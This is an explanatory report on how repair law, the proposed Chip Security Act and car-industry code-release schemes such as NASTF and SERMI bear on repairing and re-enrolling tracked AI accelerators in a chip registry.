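Colorado's act also doesn't authorize owners or repairers to alter equipment so that it no longer complies with federal or state law. If a federal rule required an accelerator to report its location, a repairer couldn't cite the act as permission to remove the reporting software.

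Neither clause exempts parts pairing. The clauses limit what a manufacturer must hand over and what an owner may change, but they don't allow a manufacturer to disable a working module. A manufacturer that did so under federal orders would need to rely on the US Constitution, under which valid federal law overrides conflicting state law.

Congress can override state law expressly, or it can regulate a subject so completely that it leaves the states no room. Otherwise, a court looks for a conflict by asking whether a company can obey both laws and whether the state law would seriously obstruct the purpose of the federal one. A federal regulation can override state law in the same way as a statute.

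If a federal rule required accelerators only to report to a registry, manufacturers could easily obey both it and Colorado's ban. If the rule instead required manufacturers to detect smuggled chips but let them choose the method, they could choose one that left unregistered modules running. A manufacturer that chose to disable every unregistered module would have created the conflict itself. Colorado's ban would probably still apply, unless a court decided that the freedom to choose was an important part of the federal plan.

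If the federal rule required an accelerator in Colorado to stop working until someone re-enrolled it, no manufacturer could obey both that rule and Colorado's act, and the federal rule would prevail. Informal pressure from federal officials would not override the act, so a chip maker that added a lock because an official suggested it would still have to comply with Colorado's law.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

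The Chip Security Act is the main federal bill on tracking AI chips. The version offered as an amendment to the House defense bill in June 2026 would not require that kind of lock. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days to recommend ways to detect smuggled chips and 270 days to propose rules. Within a year, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered data-center chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to let someone verify whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern.

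Despite its name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. A company could meet the requirement with regular inspections at the customer's site, or with periodic statements from a reliable company that it can account for every chip. It could also use software that exchanges signals with a trusted server to estimate the chip's location. Commerce could accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

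The amendment explicitly does not direct Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", which would disable a chip or restrict where it runs. It also does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware for verifying location, or to apply the rules to chips in the United States.

Under the disclaimer, the act can't be read as directing Commerce to require kill switches, but Commerce isn't clearly forbidden from requiring them under its other powers, which the amendment expressly preserves. Manufacturers could also still add one voluntarily. After two years, Commerce would have to study possible improvements, including ways to prevent "unauthorized use", and could consider a lock again then.

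The federal exclusion of chips in the United States matters more for Colorado. The state's ban protects equipment sold or used in Colorado, while the federal rules would cover an accelerator in a Denver data center only if someone exported it. The amendment has no clause displacing state law, and the federal and state rules would overlap so little that one is hardly necessary.

The two laws could still affect the same firmware, because chip makers prefer to use one version everywhere. If a manufacturer decided to lock exported modules after a repair, it might have to turn that feature off in Colorado. That would be inconvenient, but the manufacturer couldn't easily claim that the laws conflict if it could obey both by changing a setting.

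The federal bill could affect repair more through its certification requirement than through locks. A company that chooses to account for its chips with periodic statements must certify that it keeps secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. The text mentions repair "to the extent" that the company does the work or directly supervises it. This could mean that the company only has to vouch for its own repairs, or that it should not let anyone else repair the chips unsupervised. A cautious company would follow the stricter reading, which favors in-house and authorized repair over independent workshops.

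Commerce could also keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require information from companies that design, make, sell, guard, distribute or export the chips. That list doesn't name repairers, so if an independent company replaced a module abroad, Commerce would probably have to learn about it from the owner or the manufacturer.

The final rule could require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, but Commerce would have to consider the "reasonable time" needed to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. A company could use that time to find out whether the failed check was caused by smuggling or a broken network card.

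### The bill's progress in Congress

Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro on charges of diverting NVIDIA processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the case had given the effort new urgency. Chairman Brian Mast argued in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

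By July, senators planned to add the bill and two others restricting chip technology to the annual defense bill, according to a news report republished in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The report described significant opposition to all three from the technology industry. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents NVIDIA and other chip makers, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

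Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, however, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives privately responded to the idea of chip tracking with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They never put it in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. But later that month the company decided to require Fleet Intelligence at some foreign data centers, which makes Foster's account easier to believe.

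Senate Banking chair Tim Scott first signaled support for the chip bills on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which cites Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the bills needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense package. As of December 4, the Chip Security Act looked likely to go into the package but was not yet law. Negotiators could have changed the June wording, including the disclaimers and the passage on repair.

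### Whether chip buyers will push back as phone owners did

Apple changed its pairing rules under pressure from millions of phone owners, a well-organized repair movement and several state legislatures. A similar campaign over accelerators looks unlikely for now, though this is an inference from who buys and repairs them, not a survey finding.

The largest buyers are cloud companies that order accelerators by the thousand. They employ their own technicians, keep spare modules and can negotiate repair terms in advance. If a lock kept their servers idle, they would probably complain to the chip maker before going to a legislator. Phone owners can't negotiate with Apple, so a repair law is much more valuable to them.

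The fight over SB26-090 gives some support to this view. The summaries of the two hearings list no cloud company or AI chip maker among the witnesses, although the bill would have affected the repair of data-center equipment. Some of these companies may have let trade associations speak for them, and others may not have cared much because their contracts already gave them what they needed.

A private contract does not help the next owner. Resellers, maintenance companies and smaller data centers that buy used accelerators are the closest equivalent to phone refurbishers. They need a module to work after its first owner has sold it and the warranty has ended. Bone says his former company maintained Air Force computer systems that were more than 15 years old, and was the only company left that could. AI chips may become obsolete faster than those systems, but universities and small companies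 could still want them long after the largest cloud companies have replaced them.

These businesses' allies are small-business lobbyists, recyclers, security professionals and repair groups, who helped defeat a bill backed by Cisco and IBM after it had passed the state Senate. Techdirt expects Cisco and IBM to try again. The first lawsuits under Colorado's act involve business equipment, so manufacturers can't assume that only phone owners will use the act.

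The repair movement has no chip equivalent of Error 53. Accelerators today generally run in any compatible server, and nobody has had thousands of them stop working after a software update. A campaign would be easier to organize if a government registry treated ordinary repairs as smuggling or a manufacturer locked replacement modules. Even then, few customers would be affected, and some would rather settle quietly than tell their own customers about an outage.

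National security concerns would also make it politically harder to apply repair law to AI chips. Cisco struggled to persuade a Colorado committee that repairing a switch was dangerous. A chip maker could cite smuggling prosecutions and a unanimous committee vote in Congress, and legislators who rejected the argument for switches might accept it for accelerators.

However, chip makers and repairers may agree on the question of reduced function. Customers abroad have little reason to buy a chip that the American government can switch off, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to oppose kill switches. They have much less reason to object to record-keeping rules that steer repairs toward themselves and their partners.

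Independent repairers may therefore get more from the federal rulemaking than from another campaign for state laws. The June text would require Commerce to consult companies in the chip supply chain and experts in fields such as hardware security, export compliance and privacy. It doesn't mention repairers, but a company that replaces failed modules could reasonably claim to be part of the supply chain.

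## How car makers release security codes to independent repairers

Repairers who want a say in the chip rules can cite the car industry as a precedent. American car makers have released anti-theft codes to vetted mechanics and locksmiths since 2008, and a common European scheme has been spreading since 2023. Both let someone who doesn't work for the manufacturer restore a security binding, and both identify the person who did it. With Apple's Repair Assistant, by contrast, Apple checks the part and any lock on it but doesn't vet the repairer.

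### Why a new key won't start the car

Most modern car keys contain a chip. When the driver tries to start the car, an anti-theft system called the immobilizer sends the chip a challenge, much as a device can challenge a newly fitted part. If a registered key returns the correct response, the immobilizer signals the engine's control unit to let the engine run. Designs vary, but a car usually has two bindings, one between the key and the immobilizer and another between the immobilizer and the control unit.

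A newly cut key may turn in the lock, but the car won't start if the key isn't enrolled with the immobilizer. Replacing a control unit can cause the same problem, because a new unit shares no secret with the immobilizer and one from a scrapped car may still hold that car's secret. Enrolling the key or control unit often means connecting a diagnostic tool and entering a code that the car maker holds for that particular vehicle.

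A thief can use the same procedure to enroll their own key. The National Automotive Service Task Force (NASTF), a nonprofit, runs the American scheme for releasing the codes. According to its *Scan Tool Validation Program FAQ's* (2025), "Add a Key" has become the function thieves most often use to steal a car with a scan tool, the handheld computer that mechanics plug into cars. Car makers therefore have a good reason not to publish the codes. But if they gave the codes only to dealers, independent shops would lose much of the work on keys and control units.

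### Who can join the American registry

Car makers release security codes to independent repairers through NASTF's Secure Data Release Model. Automotive Fleet (2008) reported that NASTF spent more than three years developing the model and released it to the collision-repair industry in February 2008. In an agreement from the same year, car makers promised independent shops access to repair information reasonably equivalent to what dealers get. NASTF's *Bridging the Gap* (2026) explains that the agreement extends a federal emissions rule to all of a car's systems, including the immobilizer.

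Only people on NASTF's registry of vehicle security professionals can get the codes. NASTF's *VSP Registry & Secure Data Release Model Terms and Conditions of Use* (2025) limits the registry to people at licensed businesses in the United States and Canada that mainly serve vehicle owners directly. Applicants undergo a criminal background check. A felony conviction may exclude them, and so may an arrest, which seems harsh on someone who hasn't been convicted.

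Applicants also provide two professional references and proof of liability insurance, plus a locksmith's license if their state requires one. NASTF charges $100 for the application and $335 for a two-year license, and approval typically takes two to three weeks. A colleague in the same shop needs a separate credential. It costs $150 for two years plus the application fee, and the shop must carry a $100,000 bond against employee dishonesty, according to NASTF.

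### How a code reaches the repairer

Suppose a customer has lost every key to a car. A registered locksmith would replace them as follows.

1. The locksmith meets the customer at the car.
2. The locksmith checks the customer's driver's license and the car's title or registration. The names and addresses must match, and so must the vehicle identification number (VIN) on the car and on the papers.
3. The locksmith logs in to the car maker's website with the NASTF credential and obtains the key code and the immobilizer code, usually for a fee.
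4. The locksmith cuts a key and enrolls it. NASTF's terms forbid storing the codes, sending them electronically or using them to make a key to send by mail.
5. Within five days of obtaining the codes, the locksmith completes a customer authorization form, known as a D1, in NASTF's system and uploads a picture of the customer's proof of identity.

Mechanics use the same route to get codes for replacing or reprogramming a control unit. According to NASTF's *VSP Registry (SDRM)*, some car makers also require the credential to access a car's secure gateway, which blocks commands from unrecognized tools, and one requires it to buy theft-related parts.

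The five-day allowance in the last step is a weakness because the car maker can release a code before anyone has filed the form, relying on the locksmith to have checked the papers honestly. A dishonest locksmith could steal a car this way but would leave a record linking the codes to their own name, so the scheme probably deters insiders more than it stops them.

NASTF suspends an account immediately and without notice if the police or the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an insurers' anti-fraud organization, links a reported theft to the account holder's credential. It can also audit a professional's use of the codes, and the professional has seven days to respond. Anyone on the registry who knows of misuse must report it or risk removal.

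A suspended professional has ten business days to appeal to a committee of seven. One member sits on NASTF's board, and the other six come from repair shops, car makers, locksmiths and tool companies. Once the file is complete, the committee has ten business days to meet and another 14 days to announce its decision. A wrongly suspended locksmith could therefore lose about a month of key work. The committee's decision is final, and those who appeal must agree not to go to court afterwards. The committee also hears complaints that a car maker has refused a professional the terms it offers to others.

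### Numbers and misuse

The registry had 6,000 professionals in August 2018, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *National Automotive Service Task Force releases redesigned security program* (2018). One slide in a NASTF presentation lists 10,753 people in the program as of January 16, 2026, although another gives the figure as "over 9000". The program covers 21 brands.

CollisionWeek's *NASTF Highlights SDRM Vetting as Programming-Tool Vehicle Theft Threats Evolve* (2026) reports more than 471,000 secure transactions in the year to May 2026. That is about 44 for each registered professional. At that rate, the $435 a new member pays for the first two years comes to about $5 a transaction, before insurance and the car makers' own charges. Vetting is therefore cheap for a busy locksmith, but it costs more per transaction for a garage that replaces two immobilizers a year.

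NASTF doesn't appear to have published how many accounts it has suspended or how many thefts have been traced to registered professionals. The 471,000 transactions show that the scheme is useful to repairers, but without those figures it is unclear whether it is secure.

The criminal cases suggest that thieves often bypass the registry. The U.S. Department of Justice's *International Car Theft Ring Busted* describes a group accused of stealing mainly recent Hondas and Acuras with devices that reprogrammed the cars to accept blank key fobs. A New York theft ring allegedly bought or otherwise obtained key codes from "unlawful websites" in 2020, according to The White Plains Examiner. That case is more worrying for a registry because someone with legitimate access may have supplied the codes.

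Many aftermarket scan tools can enroll a key without a visit to the car maker's website, so they can be used to bypass the registry. NASTF now asks toolmakers to check the user's credential before the tool performs a security function. The user enters a NASTF identifier and a passcode from a phone app, and NASTF logs the transaction. Without a connection, the tool can work for 24 hours and upload its records later.

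Silverstein recounts in *Unpacking the NASTF Static* that repairers reacted with an online uproar when this program was announced. Some of them would now need a paid credential to use functions of tools they already owned. NASTF's *Scan Tool Security Validation Program* describes the program as voluntary for toolmakers, so it has spread gradually. XTOOL checks credentials on all its tools, and Autel began with one key programmer on September 1, 2026, according to Pike in *Autel KM100 To Require NASTF Validation Sept. 1*. A thief can still look for a tool from a company that hasn't joined.

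### The European certificate

The European scheme, SERMI (security-related repair and maintenance information), has a firmer legal basis than the American one. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1244* (2021) amended the EU's rules on approving new vehicles to include procedures for accessing vehicle security information. Car makers and independent businesses manage the scheme jointly, according to *SERMI scheme* by ILAC, the international association of accreditation bodies. Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Independent Operators (IOs)* explains that one certificate replaces the separate ones each brand used to require.

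MOT Trade News' *SERMI scheme goes live in UK* (2026) describes how a British garage joins.

1. The garage applies to a conformity assessment body, an organization accredited to inspect repair businesses. It must show that it is a genuine repair business and has at least €1 million of liability insurance.
2. The garage's legal representative and every technician who wants access undergo a criminal-record check. Each technician also needs two years' experience or an approved qualification.
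3. Digidentity, which runs the scheme's Trust Centre, verifies each person's identity through a phone app and issues a digital certificate that is valid for five years.
4. The assessment body audits the paperwork, sometimes visits the garage, and authorizes the business and its technicians.

For each job, the technician must file a repair order, check the VIN and verify the customer, according to DEKRA's *Security Related Vehicle Repair and Maintenance Information (SERMI)*. The technician can then obtain security data from any participating brand.

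Unlike the certificate in a phone part or GPU, which identifies a component, a SERMI certificate identifies a person. According to Digidentity's *SERMI Information for Conformity Assessment Bodies*, the assessment body manages that person's authorization separately, using tools from the Trust Centre. Presumably a technician who loses authorization can still prove their identity but can no longer obtain codes.

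The Commission planned to start SERMI throughout the EU on August 1, 2023, but some countries had no accredited body to inspect garages. The organizers switched to a phased start, with Sweden due to begin that October, according to Kiwa's *Effective date for mandatory SERMI certification postponed*. Kiwa's *New implementation date for mandatory SERMI certification* gives planned dates of February 2024 for Norway, Denmark and Finland, and April 2024 for the Netherlands and Belgium. Brunamonti's *What is SERMI, and why is it important?* (2024) reports that Italy got approval to start in February 2025. By July 2025 the scheme was still rolling out across 28 European countries and the UK, according to Bureau Veritas' *How SERMI certification impacts vehicle and passenger safety* (2025).

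Britain joined the scheme on April 1, 2026. MOT Trade News calls Britain the first country outside the EU to implement it in full, but that seems wrong unless Norway missed its earlier date. The scheme is voluntary for car makers in Britain. Twenty-two brands had signed up at launch, but Volkswagen Group's brands had not.

SERMI membership in Britain costs about £1,800 for five years, or £360 a year. A garage that does one security job a month would pay £30 a job, which it might struggle to pass on to customers. According to Garage Talk's *Voluntary SERMI UK scheme offers minimal business case for garages*, the Independent Automotive Aftermarket Federation, a British trade body, sees little reason for garages to join if they rarely code keys or repair locks. Those garages can instead send the work to an authorized mobile technician or remote service.

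| | NASTF registry | SERMI |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | United States and Canada | Most of the EU, with different start dates, and the UK |
| Credential lasts | Two years | Five years |
| Basic cost | $435 for the first two years | About £1,800 for five years in the UK |
| Enrollment | 10,753 in January 2026 | No total apparently published |
| Figures on misuse | None apparently published | None apparently published |

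The EU has since allowed similar checks for ordinary diagnostics. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/699*, in force since June 2026, lets car makers require authentication of the diagnostic tool and its user, and keep records of access. Under the earlier rules, they couldn't impose extra conditions for cybersecurity reasons on independent repairers.

The regulation also requires records to refer to repairers by pseudonyms, so that a car maker can't use its security logs to study a rival garage's business. A car maker can seek details after a security incident or serious abuse, and can suspend access temporarily, but the public authority that approves vehicles oversees the suspension.

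### What access costs a repair shop

Registration fees are a small part of the burden on shops. In *Closing Shop*, Wiens, Proctor and O'Reilly (2026) surveyed independent repair shops across the United States and estimated that a repair needing manufacturer software takes a median of 1.25 extra hours, spent buying and downloading software, logging in and waiting. About one in five repairs at these shops needs such software, and 88 percent of the mechanics surveyed had turned away work in the past year because they couldn't get or afford the software.

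The three authors work for iFixit, US PIRG Education Fund and FULU, which all campaign for access to repair. They checked manufacturers' software prices, read the contracts that mechanics have to accept, and built a model to estimate national totals from the survey answers. In their executive summary, they don't say how many mechanics they surveyed or how they chose them. Mechanics with a grievance about software may have been more likely to answer.

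The 88 percent figure also counts a mechanic who turned away one car all year the same as one who turns cars away every week. It shows that the problem is common among the mechanics who answered, but not how much work they lost.

Wiens and colleagues put the national total at 83 million hours a year, worth about $12 billion. That is roughly $145 an hour, the price a shop charges for a mechanic's time. This rate probably overstates the waste, because a mechanic can often work on another car while software downloads. The estimate also covers all manufacturer software, and most of these repairs probably don't involve anti-theft codes, so it can't be used to work out the cost of NASTF's checks.

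The survey shows that under both release schemes, a mechanic who has been vetted to request codes may still have to buy each brand's software and subscription. Wiens and colleagues want legislators to make basic diagnostic software free, cap the price of other software and stop manufacturers from requiring secure gateways for regular repairs. They also found parts pairing in cars, where it can stop a shop from reusing a good part from a scrapped vehicle.

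### Colorado's secure release systems

Colorado's repair law permits a similar system for farm machines and powered wheelchairs. If a repair disables an electronic security lock on one of these machines, the manufacturer must provide what the owner or an independent repairer needs to reset it, but may do so "through appropriate secure release systems".

The phrase resembles the name of NASTF's model, but the act doesn't mention NASTF or define "appropriate". Presumably a manufacturer could verify a repairer's identity and keep a log. It must also offer independents terms that match the best it gives authorized repairers, so it would have trouble justifying a background check that only independents had to pass. A three-week approval process would hardly be appropriate for someone whose wheelchair won't move, though it might be tolerable for an independent tractor repairer in winter.

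The clause doesn't help data centers, because the act expressly excludes other digital equipment from it. A chip maker could still set up a secure release system voluntarily, but the act's general duty to share repair tools doesn't include a similar permission to vet recipients.

### What would work for AI chips

The way the car schemes are governed would also work well for AI chips. A chip maker that sells repairs has an interest in deciding who else may do them, so a separate body that includes repairers should vet applicants and hear appeals. The European use of pseudonyms would also help. NVIDIA could confirm that an authorized technician had replaced a module without learning which competitor had won the contract, and an export agency could obtain the technician's name if the module later turned up in the wrong country.

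NASTF gives mechanics a free identifier for passing through secure gateways and requires background checks only for security work. Similarly, someone who replaces a fan or reads an error log in a data center shouldn't need a credential. Vetting makes sense only for a technician who changes the record of which accelerator belongs where.

The offline mode would suit data centers that keep their servers off the internet, provided the technician uploads the record afterwards. A false record would also be easier to undo than a leaked car code, because an official who finds a false entry in a chip registry can correct it and look for the chip, while a thief who has enrolled a key can already start the car.

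The number of transactions shouldn't be an obstacle. If a fleet of 100,000 GPUs needed 4,500 new modules a year, that would be less than a hundredth of the transactions NASTF's members already handle.

Ownership would be much harder to prove for an accelerator than for a car. A locksmith can compare a government-issued title, a driver's license and a number on the car. No government issues titles for accelerators, and a used one may come with only a reseller's invoice. The owner is usually a company, so the technician would also have to confirm that the person giving instructions is authorized to act for it. When a company owns a car, NASTF already asks for a driver's license and proof of employment, but it doesn't require a picture of the employee's ID.

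The bigger difference is that the check on car repairs protects the car's owner, who wants the locksmith to turn thieves away. The owner's consent is therefore good evidence that the job is honest. With export controls, the chips' owner may be the smuggler. A customer authorization form signed by a company that has diverted 100 GPUs proves very little, and a technician who depends on that company for work may not ask many questions. A chip registry would need evidence from someone else, such as the supplier of the replacement or whoever received the failed module.

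Car owners also have to use some route, authorized or not, because the car won't start otherwise. An accelerator runs even if no one has updated its record, so its owner will pay for a registered technician only if a missing record causes trouble later, at an audit or when the company applies for its next export license.

Limited geographic coverage could be the slowest problem to solve. NASTF credentials are available only in the United States and Canada, and SERMI fell behind schedule because some European countries had nobody accredited to inspect garages. Export auditors are most interested in chips outside the United States, including in Malaysia and Singapore. Someone would have to set up vetting there before independent repairers could take part.

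## How a repaired or replaced accelerator could be re-enrolled

Vetting repairers abroad would determine who may change a chip's record, but a re-enrollment procedure must also specify what evidence they provide, who approves the change, and whether the chip can run in the meantime. No government or company appears to have published a complete procedure for repaired accelerators, so the requirements and steps below combine elements of security standards, the car schemes and proposals for chip registries.

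Those proposals concentrate on sales. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that governments could require chip producers, sellers and resellers to report transfers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme in which owners would register their chips and locations with a central regulator, and each sale would require an update. Fist and Grunewald proposed in 2023 that owners report possession, transfer and decommissioning, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). These schemes don't clearly cover a module that spends two months in a workshop, because its owner has neither sold nor scrapped it.

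### Requirements that an outsider can test

A re-enrollment system has to let people repair servers and let auditors keep track of chips. Writing these goals as specific requirements, each with a test, makes it easier to judge whether a system meets them.

| Goal | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | A server regains full function with any working accelerator that fits it | An independent company fits a used module, and the server performs as it did before the fault |
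| Repair | Independents get the same terms as the manufacturer's technicians | Approval times and refusal rates are about equal for similar jobs |
| Repair | The tools are free | A repairer completes a re-enrollment without paying for software or a subscription |
| Repair | Approval has a time limit | The registry publishes its waiting times, and even the slowest cases meet the limit |
| Oversight | Each live chip has exactly one current record | An auditor picks chips at random and finds one record for each, then picks records and finds the chips |
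| Oversight | Retired identities stay retired | A trial request to enroll a retired chip fails and alerts the auditor |
| Oversight | Every change has an accountable author | An auditor can trace any change to a person and a company |

The auditor has to check in both directions because a set of records can look perfect while unrecorded chips run in the next room.

Even if the tools are free, repairers could still be charged a fee for vetting, as car mechanics are, as long as the manufacturer's own technicians need the same credential.

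The goals of repairers and auditors conflict less than they might seem to. A registry can record a chip without slowing it, so the two groups have little to disagree about when the chip is approved quickly. The difficult design choices concern delayed or refused approvals.

### A permanent identity and a replaceable credential

A chip's record has to survive a change of owner, but the chip shouldn't carry an owner's name forever. IEEE's *Secure Device Identity* (2009), a standard for network equipment, solves this by giving a device two kinds of identifier. The manufacturer provides a globally unique initial identifier, or IDevID, which the device stores so that it can't be changed. A network administrator can then add local identifiers, called LDevIDs. Pfaff explains in *Secure Device Identity Profile* that an LDevID can contain information about where the device is used, such as its network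 address, but an IDevID can't.

In an accelerator, the certificate for the identity key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU could serve as the IDevID. The LDevID would be a site credential that names the owner and the data center. When the owner sells the chip, they delete the site credential and the buyer gets a new one, but the factory identity stays the same. An auditor can then follow one chip through several owners, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know who those owners are.

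Nobody can feasibly transfer an LDevID to a device with a different IDevID without knowing its private key. This is useful for repair records because an approval for one replacement module can't be copied to an unregistered one.

The alternative, fusing the owner's key into the chip, would cause the same resale problems as AMD's lock on its server processors. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* points out that equipment sent back to the manufacturer for repair would also stay tied to its original owner's keys.

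### How OpenTitan changes a chip's owner

OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, divides identity in much the same way. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, each chip gets a Creator Identity at the factory and a new Owner Identity whenever its ownership changes. The Creator Identity endorses the Owner Identity, so an outsider can confirm that a known chip has a new owner.

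In OpenTitan's draft protocol, a sale to a particular buyer works as follows.

1. The seller signs an unlock command that contains the buyer's public key and a random number stored in the chip. The number changes after every successful command, so nobody can reuse an old one.
2. The chip checks the signature and unlocks, but only for that buyer. The seller then ships it.
3. The buyer installs new keys and firmware and restarts the chip. If it finds no valid new firmware, it starts with the seller's settings and the buyer can try again.
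4. The buyer signs an activation command, and the chip locks to its new owner.

The seller can also unlock the chip for any buyer. Either way, the transfer happens "without assistance (or interference) from the manufacturer", which is what an independent reseller needs.

Re-enrollment can fail if the owner loses the unlock key or goes bankrupt. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* states that the manufacturer can endorse a new owner for an unlocked chip but can't unlock a locked one. This protects owners from the manufacturer, but a liquidator could be left with chips that nobody can transfer.

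Hillier and Zhang, two NVIDIA engineers, chose differently in a specification for the Open Compute Project, a group that shares designs for data-center hardware. In their design, an owner resets the device to a default state and the next owner claims it from there, so the seller and buyer never have to exchange keys. If the owner has lost the unlock key, the manufacturer can reset the device during a repair. Manufacturers may let owners turn this override off, but an owner who does so and then loses the key could be left with a device that doesn't work. CHIPS Alliance says this method is being added to Caliptra, an open design for the security hardware inside data-center chips.

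The engineers' design gives repairers more leeway. OpenTitan's process for selling a chip to a named buyer is better for auditors because the chip passes directly from one known company to another, whereas a reset leaves it without an owner for a while. A registry could cover that period by keeping the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer signs for it.

Both designs also use the owner's keys to decide which firmware may run. A chip registry should adopt the signatures but not this control over firmware. The site credential should be only a record, so that it can be out of date for a day without interrupting work. If it controlled whether an accelerator could start, a lost key or a late approval would stop a working chip.

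### From a failed module to a new binding

Suppose GPU A fails in a data center in Singapore, and an independent maintenance company replaces it with a used one, GPU B. Re-enrollment could go as follows.

1. The owner reports the fault and signs the report with a key that the registry has on file. If A still responds, it signs a fresh random number from the registry, which shows that it is still there. The registry checks that A's current record names this owner.
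2. The registry suspends A's record, or retires it if A has been destroyed. Whoever takes A away, such as a workshop or a recycler, signs a receipt.
3. The repairer fits B, and B signs another random number. The registry checks B's certificate up to the manufacturer's root and confirms that nobody has revoked it or reported B stolen. It also looks for an existing record. If B has had another owner, that company must have signed a release.
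4. The owner signs a statement that B replaces A at this site, and the repairer signs the same statement with a personal credential. The registry checks both signatures and confirms that the repairer's credential is valid.
5. The registry signs a new binding that names B, its owner and its site. The owner can store it in B as the site credential.
6. The registry adds the signed statements to a permanent log, and auditors check a random sample of them.

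Only the owner and the repairer have to do anything by hand. Software can run the registry's checks in seconds, unless one fails.

Each new binding for B should also carry a number one higher than the last. OpenTitan numbers a chip's successive owners this way. If an auditor sees binding 4 in use after the registry has issued binding 5, someone is relying on an old record.

The registry should limit what each kind of request can change. *ICtoken* (2024) describes a public ledger for tracking chips. The owner authorizes each transfer with a signature, and the ledger accepts only the changes that the requested service permits. Under a similar rule, a repair request could replace A with B but couldn't also move the whole server to a different company. The blockchain that *ICtoken* uses for its ledger seems unnecessary if one trusted body signs every entry and others keep copies of the log.

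The receipt for A matters most for catching smugglers, because an owner who sold A and reported it as broken could still truthfully sign that B had replaced it. If a receipt were required, the owner would need another company to lie too, and the auditor would have a record to check.

Auditors wouldn't have to follow every module. Take a fleet with 9,000 reported failures in a year, 100 of them false. If auditors trace *n* of the modules at random, the chance that they pick at least one false report is approximately

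1 − (1 − *n*/9,000)^100

With 270 checks, or about five a week, the chance is 95 percent. This assumes that a check always exposes a false report and that the owner can't predict which modules the auditors will choose. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) similarly argues that the bill's "periodic" site inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows the date can move the evidence first.

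### Who should keep the records

NVIDIA comes closest to running such a registry today, through Fleet Intelligence. But NVIDIA may lose business whenever it approves an independent repair, and it has a commercial reason not to ask its largest customers awkward questions.

A government has no repair business to protect, and it can punish false statements. The U.S. House's June text of the Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department verify who owns an exported chip and keep a record of where it is, but wouldn't require it to. Rehman, who admits to having no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. The March committee text that Rehman quotes required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to report failed checks for diversion, but under the June text the rule "may" include one.

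Some researchers prefer an international body. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central database of each chip's ownership history, declared use and transfers. A new technical organization could run it, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, or on the satellite organization Intelsat. National customs agencies would check shipments against the database. An international registry would be fairer to foreign owners than an American one but would probably take years to negotiate. NASTF, which had to satisfy only one industry, needed more than three years to develop its scheme for car codes.

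| | Manufacturer | Government | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Already has the factory records | Can compel answers and punish lies | Doesn't sell chips or repairs |
| Risk for repair | Favors its own technicians and partners | Slow approval, or suspicion of ordinary repairs | Fees, or control by its largest members |
| Risk for oversight | Depends on the companies it reports on | Limited reach in other countries | Little power over owners who refuse to cooperate |
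| Time to set up | Shortest | About a year or more | Probably longest |

The work should probably be divided so that no single organization can both profit from refusing approval and make that refusal final. The manufacturer would certify that a chip is genuine, and a neutral body would issue bindings, vet repairers and hear appeals. The government would set the rules, inspect the records and order the body to withhold approval from particular chips or sites.

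NVIDIA could make a useful start without waiting for a new body. It could add fields to Fleet Intelligence for which module a GPU replaced and where the old one went, and let an outside repairer sign the entry. NVIDIA would still be in charge, but the inventory would include a record of each swap that it now lacks.

Storing the records may also be difficult because some countries restrict sending data abroad. The June text would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in those countries. A registry could keep owners' names in the country concerned and share only chip identifiers and record numbers, as long as an auditor could get the rest.

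*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the feasibility of a registry as high and estimates that building one would take less than a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls a registry feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories were making advanced chips as of 2023. But the small number of factories only makes the first enrollment easier. Repairs happen in data centers and workshops all over the world, so keeping the records correct will be much harder than creating them.

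### Whether the chip works while it waits

A replacement module could keep working while the registry considers the request, or stay off until the request is approved. Keeping it on is the better default for nearly all repairs.

A rule that keeps the module off mainly affects people who ask for approval, which smugglers wouldn't do. It would stop smuggled chips only if every accelerator had a built-in lock that prevented it from running without a valid binding. With such locks in place, a registry outage would keep honest owners around the world from finishing their repairs. The locks would also be hard to reconcile with Colorado's ban on using pairing to reduce function, and the June text doesn't direct Commerce to require them.

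*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that governance mechanisms should disrupt AI hardware's operation as little as possible, and that chip designers and users will adopt them only if they are highly reliable. A lock that activates after routine repairs would give both groups good reason to resist it.

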